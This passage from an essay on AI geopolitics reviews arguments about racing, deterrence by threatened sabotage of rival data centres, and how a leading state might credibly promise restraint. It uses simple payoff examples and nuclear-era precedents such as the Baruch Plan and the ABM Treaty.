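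Their case therefore depends on governments influencing each other. If racing makes the rival certain to race, racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, so holding back is better when the rival is more than one-third likely to follow. In 2025 they saw little sign that governments were racing yet. Trump's promise in September 2026 not to put on the "brakes" makes it harder to assume that Beijing expects restraint.

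### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) don't expect governments to hold back voluntarily. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a pause would prohibit, and that without verification each side would assume the other was working in secret. They think fear of sabotage would restrain governments more effectively.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival controlled it, so those states would try to stop it. They could bribe or blackmail staff, corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles. The rival could not easily protect itself. Building a large data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. If every government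 understands this, none will try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation.

They also recommend an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, and compare this with the ABM Treaty. But the United States also got a freeze on Soviet missiles in 1972, and withdrew from the treaty 30 years later.

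Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might buy useful time but could not work indefinitely. Sabotage can wreck a data centre, but better methods and chips would keep spreading until a dangerous project no longer needed a large site. Data centres may also become so secure against hackers that only missiles could threaten them. A government might then fire on a site because it wrongly believed a forbidden project was inside. Deterrence also fails if a leader does not realise that a project would provoke an attack. But they point out that an open race could also lead to nuclear war, and they do not claim to know whether the race or the threats would be more dangerous.

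Coe and Vaynman's model suggests another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless data centre by mistake. But an inspector who learns how a site gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. The more seriously a government takes the threat of sabotage, the more it has to fear from inspectors, as Saddam did. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the site and report only whether it complied. This would help, but they call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the system.

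### A leader that ties its own hands

A leading state could also keep building AI and promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable, so that a frightened rival would not attack first.

Washington would make the promise now but have to keep it after becoming far more powerful. A penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a country with superintelligence. Its leaders could also change, or the same leaders could want different things once nobody could resist them.

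Sacrifices of the kind Kydd describes, made to show peaceful intentions, may not help much here. An aggressor would gain even more than a peaceful leader from a few years without an attack, so it would willingly make the same sacrifices. Public promises are a little better, because breaking them would damage America's reputation. But a country that dominated the world might not care, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival.

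Patell and Guest suggest several measures that could begin soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their models' instructions. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Beijing would have reason to doubt the congressional measures, since the Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

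A more radical idea is to place American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. The loss of the chips would be definite, unlike damage to a reputation. But the United States would have to put enough chips at risk to outweigh the benefits of world domination, and if it became that powerful, it might take them back. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

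They are more hopeful if rivals are uncertain. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country dominance, a 50% chance that America would get there first and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 10%. If modest measures cut the chance of such a threat to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%, which might be too low for China to start a war over. The promise also has to last only until China catches up.

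This would make a preventive war less likely, but it would not limit what anyone builds or reduce the danger of losing control.

### The leader that sees no reason to sign

A government that is sure of a lasting lead may see no need for a limit. It expects to finish first, to keep its rivals from catching up or interfering, and to control what it builds. If it is right, a limit would make it give up the prize and protect it from very little. Suppose, in the earlier example, that it expects to get 17 of the 20 by going ahead, while its rival could still get 14 by fighting now. No agreement can give both what they expect, because 17 and 14 add up to more than 20.

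Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should want it at the lowest cost. It could offer a limit that slows both countries and leaves it ahead. This works only if the rival accepts second place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. One of these studies argues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other.

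The confident leader also has to be right about several things at once. Suppose it is 80% sure of each of four things: that it will finish first, that nobody will catch up or steal its work, that nobody will sabotage it, and that it can control the result. If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. They are not quite independent, since rushing to finish first makes losing control more likely. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy secrecy and the American monopoly lasted only four years.

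If the leader expects its advantage to last only a few years, W falls and a limit becomes worth considering. An early offer would also be worth more to its rival, which would still be behind. But the American lead in 1946 was temporary too, and Washington and Moscow did not agree to limit their nuclear missiles until 1972.
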